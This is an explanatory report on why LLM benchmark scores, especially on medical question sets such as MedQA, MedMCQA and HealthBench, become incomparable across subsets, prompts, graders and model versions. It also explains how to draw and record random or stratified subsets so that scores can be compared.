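# Question subsets and test protocols in language model evaluation: how they make scores incomparable, and how to sample so that scores can be compared

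## What a benchmark score measures and when two scores can be compared

Developers, hospitals and researchers compare large language models mainly by using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the fraction of items in the test that a model answers correctly. Many studies run only part of a benchmark, using their own test procedures, and then compare their results with those of other studies. Such comparisons can mislead because both the choice of items and the way the model is tested affect the score.

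In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) kept most test conditions the same for every model. They gave 28 model configurations the same 1,273 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions. Every question had four options, and no model could see images or search the web. Refusals and answers that still failed after repeated attempts counted as wrong, so every model's accuracy was calculated out of all 1,273 questions. Accuracy ranged from 67.71% to 96.86%.

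The 1,273 questions are MedQA's test split. Benchmark authors usually divide their items into a training split for teaching a model, a development or validation split for trying out settings, and a test split for the final score. Freyer and colleagues built their software using the development items and kept the test items for the evaluation. When a study uses only some of a benchmark's items, those items are its subset.

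The target population is the full range of questions about which a study wants to draw a conclusion, such as everything a US licensing exam might ask. The sampling frame is the list from which the study draws its subset, such as the MedQA test split. A well-drawn subset supports conclusions about the frame, but extending them to the target population needs a separate argument, which is often weak in medicine. Alwakeel, Nagori and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Medicine*, object that only 300 MedQA questions come from the exam provider's tutorial material, while the rest come from commercial websites, with no account of who wrote them. They add that hospital patients, unlike textbook cases, tend to have several problems at once. Even a precise MedQA score may therefore not show how well a model would do on a hospital ward.

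### Seven common question sets

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from licensing exams and mock tests that anyone could read online. The US part has 12,723 questions, which they split at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and test. The other two parts have 34,251 questions from mainland China and 14,123 from Taiwan. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, built a larger dataset of the same name, with 193,155 questions in 21 subjects from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and practice tests. They split the questions by exam, using practice tests for training, one national exam (NEET PG) for development and another (AIIMS PG) for the test.

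*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) draws on research papers whose titles are questions. The model is given the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe. Two annotators with medical training labelled 1,000 of these questions. Since 55.2% of the answers are yes, a program that always answers yes scores about 55%. The fourth medical set consists of six of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general exam benchmark. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, chose anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology.

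HealthBench, from OpenAI, uses conversations about health instead of exam questions. According to *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of conversational tests, it has 5,000 conversations averaging 2.6 turns, and physicians developed more than 48,000 criteria for grading the replies. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, used all 5,000. HealthBench also has two official subsets, HealthBench Consensus with 3,671 conversations and HealthBench Hard with 1,000. HealthBench Professional is a separate set. According to *MDIA* (2026), its 525 cases were drawn from 15,079 clinician conversations by stratified sampling (random sampling within groups).

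GPQA consists of biology, physics and chemistry questions that specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *USA* (2026) lists three nested versions, of 546, 448 and 198 questions, the smallest of which is GPQA Diamond. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) says that a question entered Diamond only if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most non-experts did not. *USA* gives human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on Diamond, while *Sanity Checks* gives the same scores for the 448-question version. The latter is much more plausible, since the original checkers could hardly have scored only 65% on questions chosen because they had answered them correctly. Models have little room left to improve on Diamond. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45% in September 2026, and the company no longer runs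 the test on new models.

SWE-bench is a programming benchmark in which a model receives a software project and a bug report and must change the code to fix the bug. The fix is then checked with the project's own tests. For the 500-task version, SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly drawn tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company discarded any task in which even one of the three found a serious defect, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, meaning the presence of test items in models' training data, and recommends a different set.

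| Question set | Whole collection | Part that studies usually score | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | 12,723 | 1,273 (test split) | Four or five options |
| MedMCQA | 193,155 | 6,150 (test) or 4,183 (development) | Four options |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 expert-labelled | 500 (test split) | Yes, no or maybe |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Six of 57 subjects | 1,089 (test split) | Four options |
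| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations | All, or a named subset | Free text, graded against criteria |
| GPQA Diamond | 546 | 198 | Four options |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2,294 | 500 | Code change, checked by tests |

### The four ingredients of a score

A score depends on the items, the protocol, the grading and the model version. The protocol is everything about how a study runs the test except the items and the model, such as the prompt, the settings, the tools and the way software extracts the answer from the model's text. Grading is strictly part of the protocol, but this report lists it separately because a new grader can change a score even when every answer stays the same.

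Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different versions of the questions. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each US question in MedQA to comply with copyright law, which left four options, but a five-option version is also in use. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports results on both. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 78.6% on five options and 81.4% on four. With no examples, it scored 74.7% on five options and 78.9% on four. These four scores for the same model span almost seven points. Adding a constant does not reliably convert scores on one version into scores on the other, because the effect of the fifth option varies by model. With worked examples, it lowered GPT-4's score by less than three points and the older GPT-3.5's by six and a half.

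The choice of split also affects whether scores can be compared. Nori and colleagues report MedMCQA scores on the development split, and Warner and colleagues ran 4,180 items, which almost exactly matches that split's size. The official test split comes from a different exam. Pal and colleagues infer that this exam is harder because the test split has a larger vocabulary, but this is weak evidence, since the test split also has nearly 50% more questions. In PubMedQA, the task can differ too. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses a variant, marked only by an asterisk after the name, that removes the abstract, so the system has to find its own evidence.

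Protocol effects can be even larger. In programming tests, the model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it act in several steps. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits for its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, and scores rose significantly. It gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and removed the older results from the default chart.

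Warner and colleagues found in early runs that their grading software marked correct answers wrong because models had not followed the required format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph where the prompt called for a short answer. They rewrote the grader to accept the option's letter, its text or both. On HealthBench, where a second language model does the grading, they replaced GPT-4.1 with the cheaper GPT-5 mini. Their HealthBench scores therefore come from a different grader than the original benchmark's, even if every conversation is the same.

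One model name can also cover several versions. Nori and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 from before its safety and instruction-following training. It scored 86.1% on four-option MedQA, compared with 81.4% for the public release.

Two scores isolate a difference between models only if the other three ingredients match or the effect of any mismatch is known. Nori and colleagues compared GPT-4's 81.4% with 60.3% for Google's Flan-PaLM, a figure they took from Singhal and colleagues because the prompting was closest to their own. Singhal and colleagues' headline result for Flan-PaLM is 67.6%, which they reached with more elaborate prompting. GPT-4's lead is about 21 points over the first Flan-PaLM figure and about 14 over the second.

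A mismatch does less harm when its size is known. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Using published results for GPT-5 Mini, it found that this would move the model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible difference is 3.2 points, for a model that solved all 484 tasks and none of the 16. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI also compared developers' reported scores with its own runs of the same models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% according to its developer and 84.8% in Epoch AI's run, while Mistral Large 2407 scored 48.6% and 51.3%. Differences of this size could change which of two models ranks higher if their scores are two points apart, but not if they are 20 points apart.

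### Why studies use subsets

The most obvious reason to use a subset is cost. Warner and colleagues put the computing cost of the models they ran themselves at about $7,100 for the automatically checkable part of their suite alone. One of their sources, MedConceptsQA, has 819,000 questions, and they used 6,000. Each programming task is expensive because a model may take many steps on it. The SWE-bench website describes Lite as a subset for less costly evaluation, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* has only 50 tasks for the same reason. Cost is now a much weaker reason to use a subset of short multiple-choice questions. The cheapest generative model in the test by Freyer and colleagues cost about five cents per 1,000 questions, so the whole MedQA test split cost roughly seven cents.

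The labour of testing by hand is a better reason to use only a subset of the questions. Some clinical products are available only as a website or an app and have no API, so a person has to paste in each question and copy out the reply. At two minutes a question, the MedQA test split would take one person more than 42 hours per product.

Free-text answers also require expert judgement. Nori and colleagues left out three question sets with long answers because judging those answers requires extensive expert analysis, and Singhal and colleagues obtained reference answers from clinicians for only a subset of their questions.

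### Random error and selection bias

Testing on a subset introduces two kinds of error. One is random error, which comes from chance in which questions are drawn. If a model would score 70% on a whole benchmark, one random subset of 100 questions might give 66% and the next 73%. As subsets get larger, their scores tend to get closer to 70% at a predictable rate. The usual measure of random error is the standard error, the typical distance between a score on a random sample and the score it estimates. The *GPQA* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of test software, reports a score of 65.2% for GPT-5.1 on the 198 Diamond questions, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The run covered the whole set, but the standard error still matters to anyone who treats those questions as a sample of hard science questions in general.

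Selection bias comes from how a study chooses its items, so adding more items chosen the same way does not reduce it. Suppose half of a benchmark is easy and half is hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones right, for an overall score of 70%. If a study picks four easy items for every hard one, the model will score about 82% whether the study uses 100 items or 10,000, but the larger sample will give a narrower confidence interval around that wrong figure.

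SWE-bench Verified Mini is a random draw of 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A score on it has no selection bias with respect to the full set, but its random error is large because there are only 50 tasks. Warner and colleagues took the first 2,500 of the 25,000 items in MedDialog, a collection of patient-doctor conversations. With that many items the random error is small, but the selection bias is unknown because it depends on how the file was ordered.

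Whether a selection is biased also depends on the target population. GPT-4o solved 16% of the full SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, the screened subset. The second figure is far too high as an estimate of performance on the original benchmark. But OpenAI wanted to measure performance on tasks that a competent programmer could solve from the description, and the first figure was too low for that because many tasks in the full set were defective. Its evidence was that scores rose within each band of difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not merely hard ones.

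Testing two models on the same skewed subset removes only part of the bias from the comparison, because the selection can change their scores by different amounts. Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on a set of official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, about 14% of which referred to images the models could not see. GPT-4 scored 86.7% on the full set and GPT-3.5 scored 53.6%. On the text-only questions, GPT-4's score was 2.9 points higher and GPT-3.5's was 1.7 points higher, so leaving out the image questions would have widened GPT-4's lead by about 1.2 points.

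## How published studies have chosen their questions

Random selection is rare even among researchers who build benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced a language model benchmark or substantially changed one. The researchers used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 522. Then 29 experts read those papers, kept 445 and recorded how each benchmark was defined, built and scored.

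Of the benchmarks, 17.1% contained some randomly sampled items, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. The most common method was targeted sampling, in which authors decide what kinds of task they want and pick items to fit; 55.2% used it at least in part. Almost half (46.2%) used stated rules to filter a larger collection. Convenience samples, which are items chosen because they were easy to get, made up all of 12.3% of the benchmarks and part of another 27.0%. The total is therefore 39.3%, although the paper's recommendations give only the 27.0% figure.

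Targeted and rule-based selection can cover a subject well, but neither gives items a known chance of selection, so a standard error has no clear meaning beyond the items themselves. Convenience samples have the further problem of carrying over choices that someone else made for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score does not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

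Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers reported an uncertainty estimate or statistical test when comparing results. All these percentages are approximate, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers reached moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialist journals, where most medical evaluations appear.

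### How many questions medical studies ask

Medical studies of chatbots often use few questions. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Medical Responses* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 60 studies from the first five months of 2023. Among the 57 that reported a number of questions, the median was 66, and the middle half used between 25 and 195. *A Preliminary Checklist (METRICS) to Standardize the Design and Reporting of Studies* (Sallam, Barakat and Sallam, 2024) covered 34 studies from 2023, which ranged from a single case to 2,576 questions.

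Studies of licensing exams use more questions. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) lists 41 of them, with a median of about 325 questions per study and a range from 30 to 2,436. Question lists in patient education studies are much shorter. Of the 30 studies in *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials*, eight used a fixed list of 5 to 35 questions.

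Grading probably explains much of the difference. Exam questions come with an answer key, so marking a longer test takes little extra work. In the review by Wei and colleagues, 41 of the 60 studies asked open-ended questions, and 39 had medical professionals rate the answers.

The source of the questions matters as much as their number. Of those 60 studies, 22 used questions the researchers wrote themselves, 21 used exam question banks and 13 used questions from public websites. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mix in 137 studies of health advice. The prompts came from expert opinion in 43 studies, from the websites of professional societies in 28 and from clinical guidelines in 24. An exam bank can serve as a sampling frame, but questions that a researcher makes up have no frame, so nobody can work out how a different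 draw would have changed the score.

Even when a sampling frame existed, few studies described drawing questions at random. Sallam and colleagues found that only four of the 34 studies they reviewed explicitly described randomisation, which received the lowest average rating of the nine items on their checklist.

Reviewers sometimes judge how representative a sample is by its size, although a small random sample can be representative. Kasagga and colleagues rated 41 studies on how representative their exam questions were, and marked down 12, all for having fewer than 200 questions.

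Exam questions and invented cases also limit what readers can conclude about patients from a score. Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, reviewed 519 studies. Only 5% of these used real patient data, according to a summary in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found that 21 of 31 studies relied on synthetic or curated cases. Such cases tend to leave out the ambiguity and missing records of ordinary practice, which could make models look better than they are.

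### What studies of the Chinese licensing exam leave out

*Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies with 51 results, most of them on the national exam for doctors. It scored each study on a 12-item checklist covering the questions, the model set-up and the evaluation, with one point for each item the study reported adequately.

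Nine of the 14 studies did not address data availability. Five did not disclose their prompts, and four did not say which year's exam they had used. Six gave no test date, and 11 did not report settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

Zong and colleagues nevertheless rated ten of the 14 studies as high quality and none as low. A study needed only ten points for the top rating, so it could qualify without disclosing its questions or prompts. The checklist, which nobody has formally validated, also rewards disclosure rather than good design, so a study can earn a point for clearly reporting a poor choice. Zong and colleagues are much more cautious about comparing scores. Because the studies differed in exam year, sampling, prompts, access and model version, they advise treating the scores as "descriptive summaries within individual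 study contexts".

### One exam, one model and five scores

The same review lets readers see how much the choice of questions might matter. Five teams, led by Ming, Fang, Wu, Tong and Wang, tested GPT-4 in Chinese on questions from the 2022 exam, which has 600 questions.

| Team | Questions | Selection | GPT-4 score | Test dates (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming | 600 | Whole exam | 72.7% | 24 April to 15 May |
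| Fang | 600 | Whole exam | 73.7% | Not given |
| Wu | 494 | Curated | 69.2% | Not given |
| Tong | 160 | Random | 81.3% | 3 to 4 May |
| Wang | 100 | Hand-picked | 84.0% | 14 February and 14 to 16 May |

The two teams that used the whole exam got scores one point apart, which suggests that repeating the test changes little when the questions stay the same. The scores on partial sets range from 69.2% to 84.0%. All five scores are above the 60% pass mark, so the choice of questions would not have affected whether GPT-4 passed, but it would have affected whether GPT-4 ranked above or below a model scoring 78%.

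Ming's and Tong's results are the best pair for separating the effect of the questions from that of the model version. Tong's team ran its test while Ming's team was running its own, and both used the web interface, so they probably had the same version of GPT-4. Their scores still differ by 8.6 points. If GPT-4 gets 72.7% of the whole exam right, the standard error for a random draw of 160 questions is about three points. The gap is nearly three times that, so random selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

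The prompt may explain some of the rest. According to Kasagga and colleagues, Tong's team put a worked example in the prompt and asked for an explanation, while Ming's and Fang's teams asked only the questions. Someone could separate the effect of the sample from that of the prompt by scoring the answers Ming's team collected on just the 160 questions in Tong's sample. The difference between that score and 72.7% would be the effect of the sample, and the rest of the 8.6 points would come from the prompt and other differences in the runs. This would take a few minutes if both teams published their question numbers and the answers to each question.

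Wu's team used different model settings as well as a different set of questions, running GPT-4 through the programming interface with temperature set to 0. If GPT-4 had given the same answers as it did for Ming's team, question selection alone could explain Wu's lower score only if the model had got 94 of the 106 omitted questions (89%) right. That is possible if Wu's team happened to leave out easy questions, but the different settings may also have contributed.

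Hand-picking questions may affect two models' scores differently. On Wang's hand-picked set, GPT-3.5 scored 56%, two points above the 54% that Ming's team reported for the whole exam, while GPT-4 scored 11 points above its own whole-exam result. GPT-4 therefore led GPT-3.5 by 28 points on the hand-picked set and by about 19 on the whole exam. Part of that difference could be chance, because the hand-picked set has only 100 questions.

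The largest discrepancy is between two studies that used the same questions. Another team, also led by a Wang, gave GPT-3.5 all 600 questions from the 2022 exam and reported 36.5%, against Ming's 54%. The gap of 17.5 points must therefore come from the model version, the prompt, the grading or an error. Zong and colleagues found no test date, access method or prompt template in that Wang team's report, so the cause cannot be identified. The gap is larger than the one between the highest and lowest GPT-4 scores in the table, so using a complete exam does not by itself make two studies comparable.

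### Five medical question sets and what their scores cover

Akdag, Bademci and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education*, tested five chatbots on seven questions about heart valve surgery. They copied the questions, such as "Why do I need surgery?" and "What does the anaesthetic involve?", word for word from the patient information page of a British and Irish society of heart and chest surgeons. Two experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written it.

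ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 5 for accuracy on all seven questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot each scored 4 on all seven. The differences were statistically significant, with p-values as low as 0.002 for individual pairs. The test assumes that the seven questions are a random sample from some larger set, but they come from one web page that surgeons wrote, with no record of how often patients ask each question. The scores therefore show only how two experts rated the answers these chatbots gave to these questions in April 2025, and cannot establish which chatbot gives better advice on mitral valve surgery in general. Akdag and colleagues call the comparisons exploratory because the question set is small.

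*Performance of large language models in reporting oral health concerns* took its questions from chatbots, because the researchers found no list of the most common questions about oral health during treatment for head and neck cancer. Two examiners each asked ChatGPT and Gemini for the ten most frequent questions, then put all 40 to eight language models. The procedure is easy to repeat, but a chatbot's list is a guess about what patients ask, and it may favour topics that language models already cover well. The score therefore applies to questions that chatbots list as common. Applying it to the questions patients ask would require comparing the list with clinic records or patient forums.

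A written selection rule makes it clearer which questions a score covers. Basdemirci and Tassoker (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, selected 233 genetics questions from the Turkish specialty exam from 2011 to 2025. A question had to concern a topic such as genes, inheritance or prenatal diagnosis, and more than two of its answer options had to name genetic diseases or syndromes. They acknowledge that the second condition may have excluded valid genetics questions.

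They may not have applied it consistently either. The questions that at least one model got wrong include one on the structure of the purine ring and another on calculating a protein's length from its nucleotides, and the answer options for these are unlikely to have been diseases.

GPT-5.1 scored 97.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.6% and Gemini Pro 3 scored 96.1%, with no significant difference between them. All three were right on the same 219 questions and wrong on the same four, so only ten of the 233 questions distinguished between them. The scores are evidence that these models can answer almost all genetics questions like those on this exam. They provide little evidence of which model is best at genetics, because the exam is too easy for all three.

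Basdemirci and Tassoker also tested the models on 40 new questions, written by one of the two, in case the exam questions were in the training data. The scores were again between 95% and 100%. This makes it less likely that memorisation explains the high scores, but one specialist's questions are a different sample from the exam and could be easier or harder.

Another approach is to choose questions that together cover a subject. For *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, researchers wrote 70 questions on anaplastic thyroid cancer, aiming to cover every category of recommendation in three sets of international guidelines. The questions fall into six areas, such as surgery and radiotherapy, with 10 to 12 in each.

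This design guards against missing a whole area of treatment, as a small random sample might. But its total score gives the areas nearly equal weight, regardless of how often doctors face those decisions. To estimate how often a model would be right in a cancer clinic, the researchers would have to reweight the areas by how often each kind of question comes up there and show that the questions within each area are typical.

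Freyer and colleagues used the whole MedQA test split rather than selecting questions from it. Because that split is a random tenth of the US questions, their scores also estimate accuracy on all the US questions. For a model scoring about 97%, the standard error of that estimate is about half a percentage point.

The scores cannot be generalized to clinical work on the same basis, and Freyer and colleagues say they did not intend MedQA as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning. A test with 1,273 exam questions gives a far more precise score than one with seven patient questions, but it is not a better guide to how well a chatbot explains heart surgery to a patient.

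### What a small hand-picked set can show

One good reason to use a small set is relevance. A surgeon who wants to know whether a chatbot can explain a particular operation will find few suitable questions in a general exam, and a random sample of 70 MedQA questions would probably contain hardly any on anaplastic thyroid cancer. Specialists can write questions on the decisions that matter in their field, including recent treatment changes that older exams do not cover.

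Another reason studies use few questions is the cost of expert grading. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people judged the models' output. They argue that automated measures cannot fully assess a free-text answer's usefulness in the clinic, and that human judgement will remain the standard for some time. Their examples include a study with 40 clinical cases and one with only six questions about carpal tunnel syndrome.

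Experts are also scarce. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found that the panels in 71 studies generally had five members or fewer. In the mitral valve study, each expert had to read 35 answers. If the study had used as many questions as the MedQA test split, each expert would have had to read 6,365 answers, which would take more than 200 hours at two minutes per answer.

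Language models can now do much of this grading, as they do for HealthBench, so the size of a study depends less on expert time than it did in 2023. Experts still have to write the grading criteria and check the model's grades on a sample of answers.

Small sets are also good for finding errors. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* used 44 expert-curated questions that parents might ask about vitamin D deficiency in children, recorded whether each answer was safe, and then looked for patterns among the unsafe ones. A single recommendation of a dangerous dose is enough to show that a chatbot can make that error, however the researchers chose the question. It makes sense to pick difficult questions for this purpose, since with a random sample the experts would spend most of their time on routine ones.

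The share of unsafe answers on such a set is not an estimate of how often parents would receive unsafe advice. It will probably be too high if the researchers looked for difficult questions, and it may be too low if they chose standard textbook questions. The absence of errors also proves little when the set is small. Even if seven questions were a random sample, a chatbot that gave bad answers to 35% of all questions would have about a 5% chance of getting all seven right.

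Comparisons between small studies are even weaker, because each team tends to write its own questions. The vitamin D study mentions two other studies from 2026 on closely related topics, one with 22 questions about rickets and one that included 15 about vitamin D. If the average ratings in these studies differed, nobody could tell whether the chatbots, the questions or the raters were responsible. Running one study's published questions on another study's chatbots would remove the difference in questions, and having the same experts grade both sets of answers would remove the difference in raters.

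## Drawing a subset that represents the whole

A study that runs only part of a benchmark can estimate the full score if every item had a known chance of selection. To draw such a subset, a researcher states the target population, lists the sampling frame, sets exclusion rules, removes duplicates, chooses a sampling method, draws the items with a recorded seed, and saves their identifiers. The researcher has to set the exclusion rules before the draw, because someone who sets them after seeing the models' answers can remove questions that a favoured model got wrong.

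### Deciding what the score should cover

A loosely stated target population can lead to the wrong choice of model. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of about 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks, labelled by subject, skill and answer format. To pick a model for an English legal chatbot, the paper averages scores on three sets of items with equal weight: law questions, reasoning questions and questions that need a free-text answer. Qwen3-30B came first with 70.7%, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B with 69.8%. But the reasoning and free-text sets were not limited to law. On the law questions alone, Llama-3-70B led with 67.7%, and Qwen3-30B came fifth with 63.8%. A narrower target population, such as "law questions that call for reasoning and a written answer", would have produced a different test.

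The next step is to list the sampling frame, which for a benchmark is usually one split of one version of a file. In *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, Baltes and Ralph (2020) point out that a larger sample does not correct a biased frame. They also question the value of random selection when a study has already discarded 99% of the population, so a report should state how many items each filter removed.

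Some exclusion rules depend on an item's content, such as leaving out questions with images when the models cannot see them. Others depend on how models answered, and these change what the score means. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds. It cut SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, to 1,000 and reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score after each stage. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. One rule removed 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages had restricted how AI companies may use those pages, and the score hardly changed, from 54.4 to 55.0.

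Haas and colleagues also favoured hard questions. When several questions shared a source, they kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, if there was one. At the end they dropped 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. That is close to the 55.1 it scored on the original set, but only because repairing or removing faulty questions had earlier raised its score by 4.4 points. Another model might gain much more from the repairs than it lost from the harder selection, so a score on SimpleQA Verified does not estimate a score on SimpleQA.

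Duplicates give one small piece of knowledge too much weight. SimpleQA, for example, contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. BenchHub tested a remedy by adding 60 copies and near-copies of ten questions to a pool of 7,715 mathematics questions. Random samples of more than 1,250 questions often included more than five duplicates. Samples drawn evenly across a map that placed similar questions close together included at most one duplicate. However, this method gives unusual questions a better chance of selection than common ones, so the sample no longer has the same mix of questions as the frame. Removing the copies from the frame first and then drawing at random is safer.

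In a log of questions from real patients, repetition shows how often people ask something. A study can keep one copy of each question and weight it by how many times it appears in the log.

### Choosing a sampling method

| Method | How the study picks items | When to use it | What the score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | By random number, with every group of that size equally likely | The frame is a single list | An estimate for the whole frame, with a standard error |
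| Stratified | At random within groups, in set proportions | Groups differ in difficulty, or each needs its own score | Estimates for the frame and for each group |
| Cluster | A random draw of bundles, such as patient cases | Each bundle is costly to prepare | An estimate for the frame, usually less precise for the same number of items |
| Purposive | By judgement, to suit an aim | The aim is to find errors or cover rare but important topics | Conclusions about the chosen items |
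| Convenience | Whatever is easiest to get | Researchers are trying out prompts and software | Conclusions about the chosen items |

Simple random sampling is a good default because it needs only a list of the items to sample from. But a small sample can, by chance, have a different mix of items from the full list. Baltes and Ralph give the example of drawing ten projects from a list that is 70% open source and getting only four open-source projects.

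Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing each group's share. The shares usually match those in the frame, which is called proportional allocation. Baltes and Ralph use "stratified" for samples with equal numbers from each group. Equal numbers help in comparing groups, but the total score then needs reweighting.

*Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves that a proportional stratified sample is at least as precise as a simple random sample of the same size, ignoring a small correction for drawing without replacement. The total variance of the item scores is the variance within groups plus the variance between them. Fixing each group's share of the sample removes the between-group variance from the sampling error. For example, if a benchmark is 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, and a model answers 95% of the easy items, 80%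 of the medium items and 40% of the hard items correctly, the total variance is 0.1275, of which 0.027 lies between groups. A proportional sample of 100 items is then as precise as a simple random sample of about 127.

Stratifying helps less when a model's accuracy varies less from group to group. For a model that scores 90%, 80% and 65% on three groups, a stratified sample of 100 items is only about as precise as a simple random sample of 105. This may be why *MINCE* (2026), a study of how to shrink benchmarks, found that simple random samples, stratified samples and samples spread across clusters of similar questions all differed from the full score by about the same amount once the subset was large enough. Stratification makes sense when a benchmark already has group labels, but creating labels just to stratify may not be worth the effort.

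Some studies also take extra items from groups where results vary most. In *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese models, each model first answers 5% of the items in every group, and its results determine how many more it gets from each. The extra precision can be slight. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) tested the idea by estimating an average score from hand-coded texts. Proportional stratification cut the variance of the estimate from 2.55 to 1.93 times that of coding every text, and the optimal allocation, with extra texts from the more variable groups, cut it only to 1.88. ReLE's approach can also make scores harder to compare, because two models may answer different items.

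Cluster sampling suits benchmarks in which several questions share a long patient record or a simulated ward. Evaluators draw cases at random and ask the model every question about each one. A model that misreads a case may get every question about it wrong, so 100 questions about 20 cases usually provide less information than 100 questions about 100 different cases. According to Baltes and Ralph, cluster sampling works best when the clusters are similar to one another and the questions within each cluster vary. Stratified sampling helps most when the groups differ from one another and the questions within each group are similar.

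In 115 software engineering articles, Baltes and Ralph found 204 sampling stages, of which 73.0% were purposive and only 8.4% were simple or stratified random. They argue against dismissing purposive samples, since a careful choice can match the population on known features better than a small random draw. That is true, but the sample may still be unusual in some way nobody considered, and a standard error does not measure that risk.

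### Drawing the items and keeping a record

A random draw requires a random number generator, so picking items that look varied doesn't count. The generator starts from a number called the seed, which lets someone else repeat the draw. The simplest method is to sort the frame by item identifier, shuffle it with the seed and take as many items from the top as the study needs. Researchers should fix the seed before running any model, since they could otherwise try several and keep the one that gives the result they like best.

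Systematic sampling takes, say, every tenth item after a random start. Each item has an equal chance of selection, and if the file is sorted by subject, the sample spreads across subjects. The method can fail if the file has a repeating pattern. If every case has five questions and the last is always the hardest, taking every tenth item could yield only the hardest questions, or none of them.

Researchers run most benchmarks with a harness, software that sends items to a model and scores the answers. Harnesses usually have a setting that limits the number of items. Without a shuffle, the setting typically selects the first items in the file, which makes a convenience sample. The documentation for Inspect, the harness from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how to shuffle items with a chosen seed. UK AISI's *inspect eval* reference page also lists an option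 for running only the items with given identifiers.

Saving the identifiers is better than saving only the seed, because the same seed can produce a different sample if the file's order or the random number software changes. The lm-evaluation-harness *CLI Reference* describes an option that takes item positions instead, such as 0, 1 and 2. Positions reliably identify the items only in the exact file they came from, so the record should also name the file's version. For a stratified sample, the record should also include each item's group and each group's share of the frame.

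### How the mix of items can reverse a ranking

The benchmark with 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard items also shows why those shares matter. Model A scores 95%, 80% and 40% on the three groups, and model B scores 90%, 80% and 65%. A study tests both on a subset in which half the items are hard.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score on whole benchmark | Score on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
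| Share of subset | 20% | 30% | 50% | | |
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 40% | 85.0% | 63.0% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 65% | 84.5% | 74.5% |

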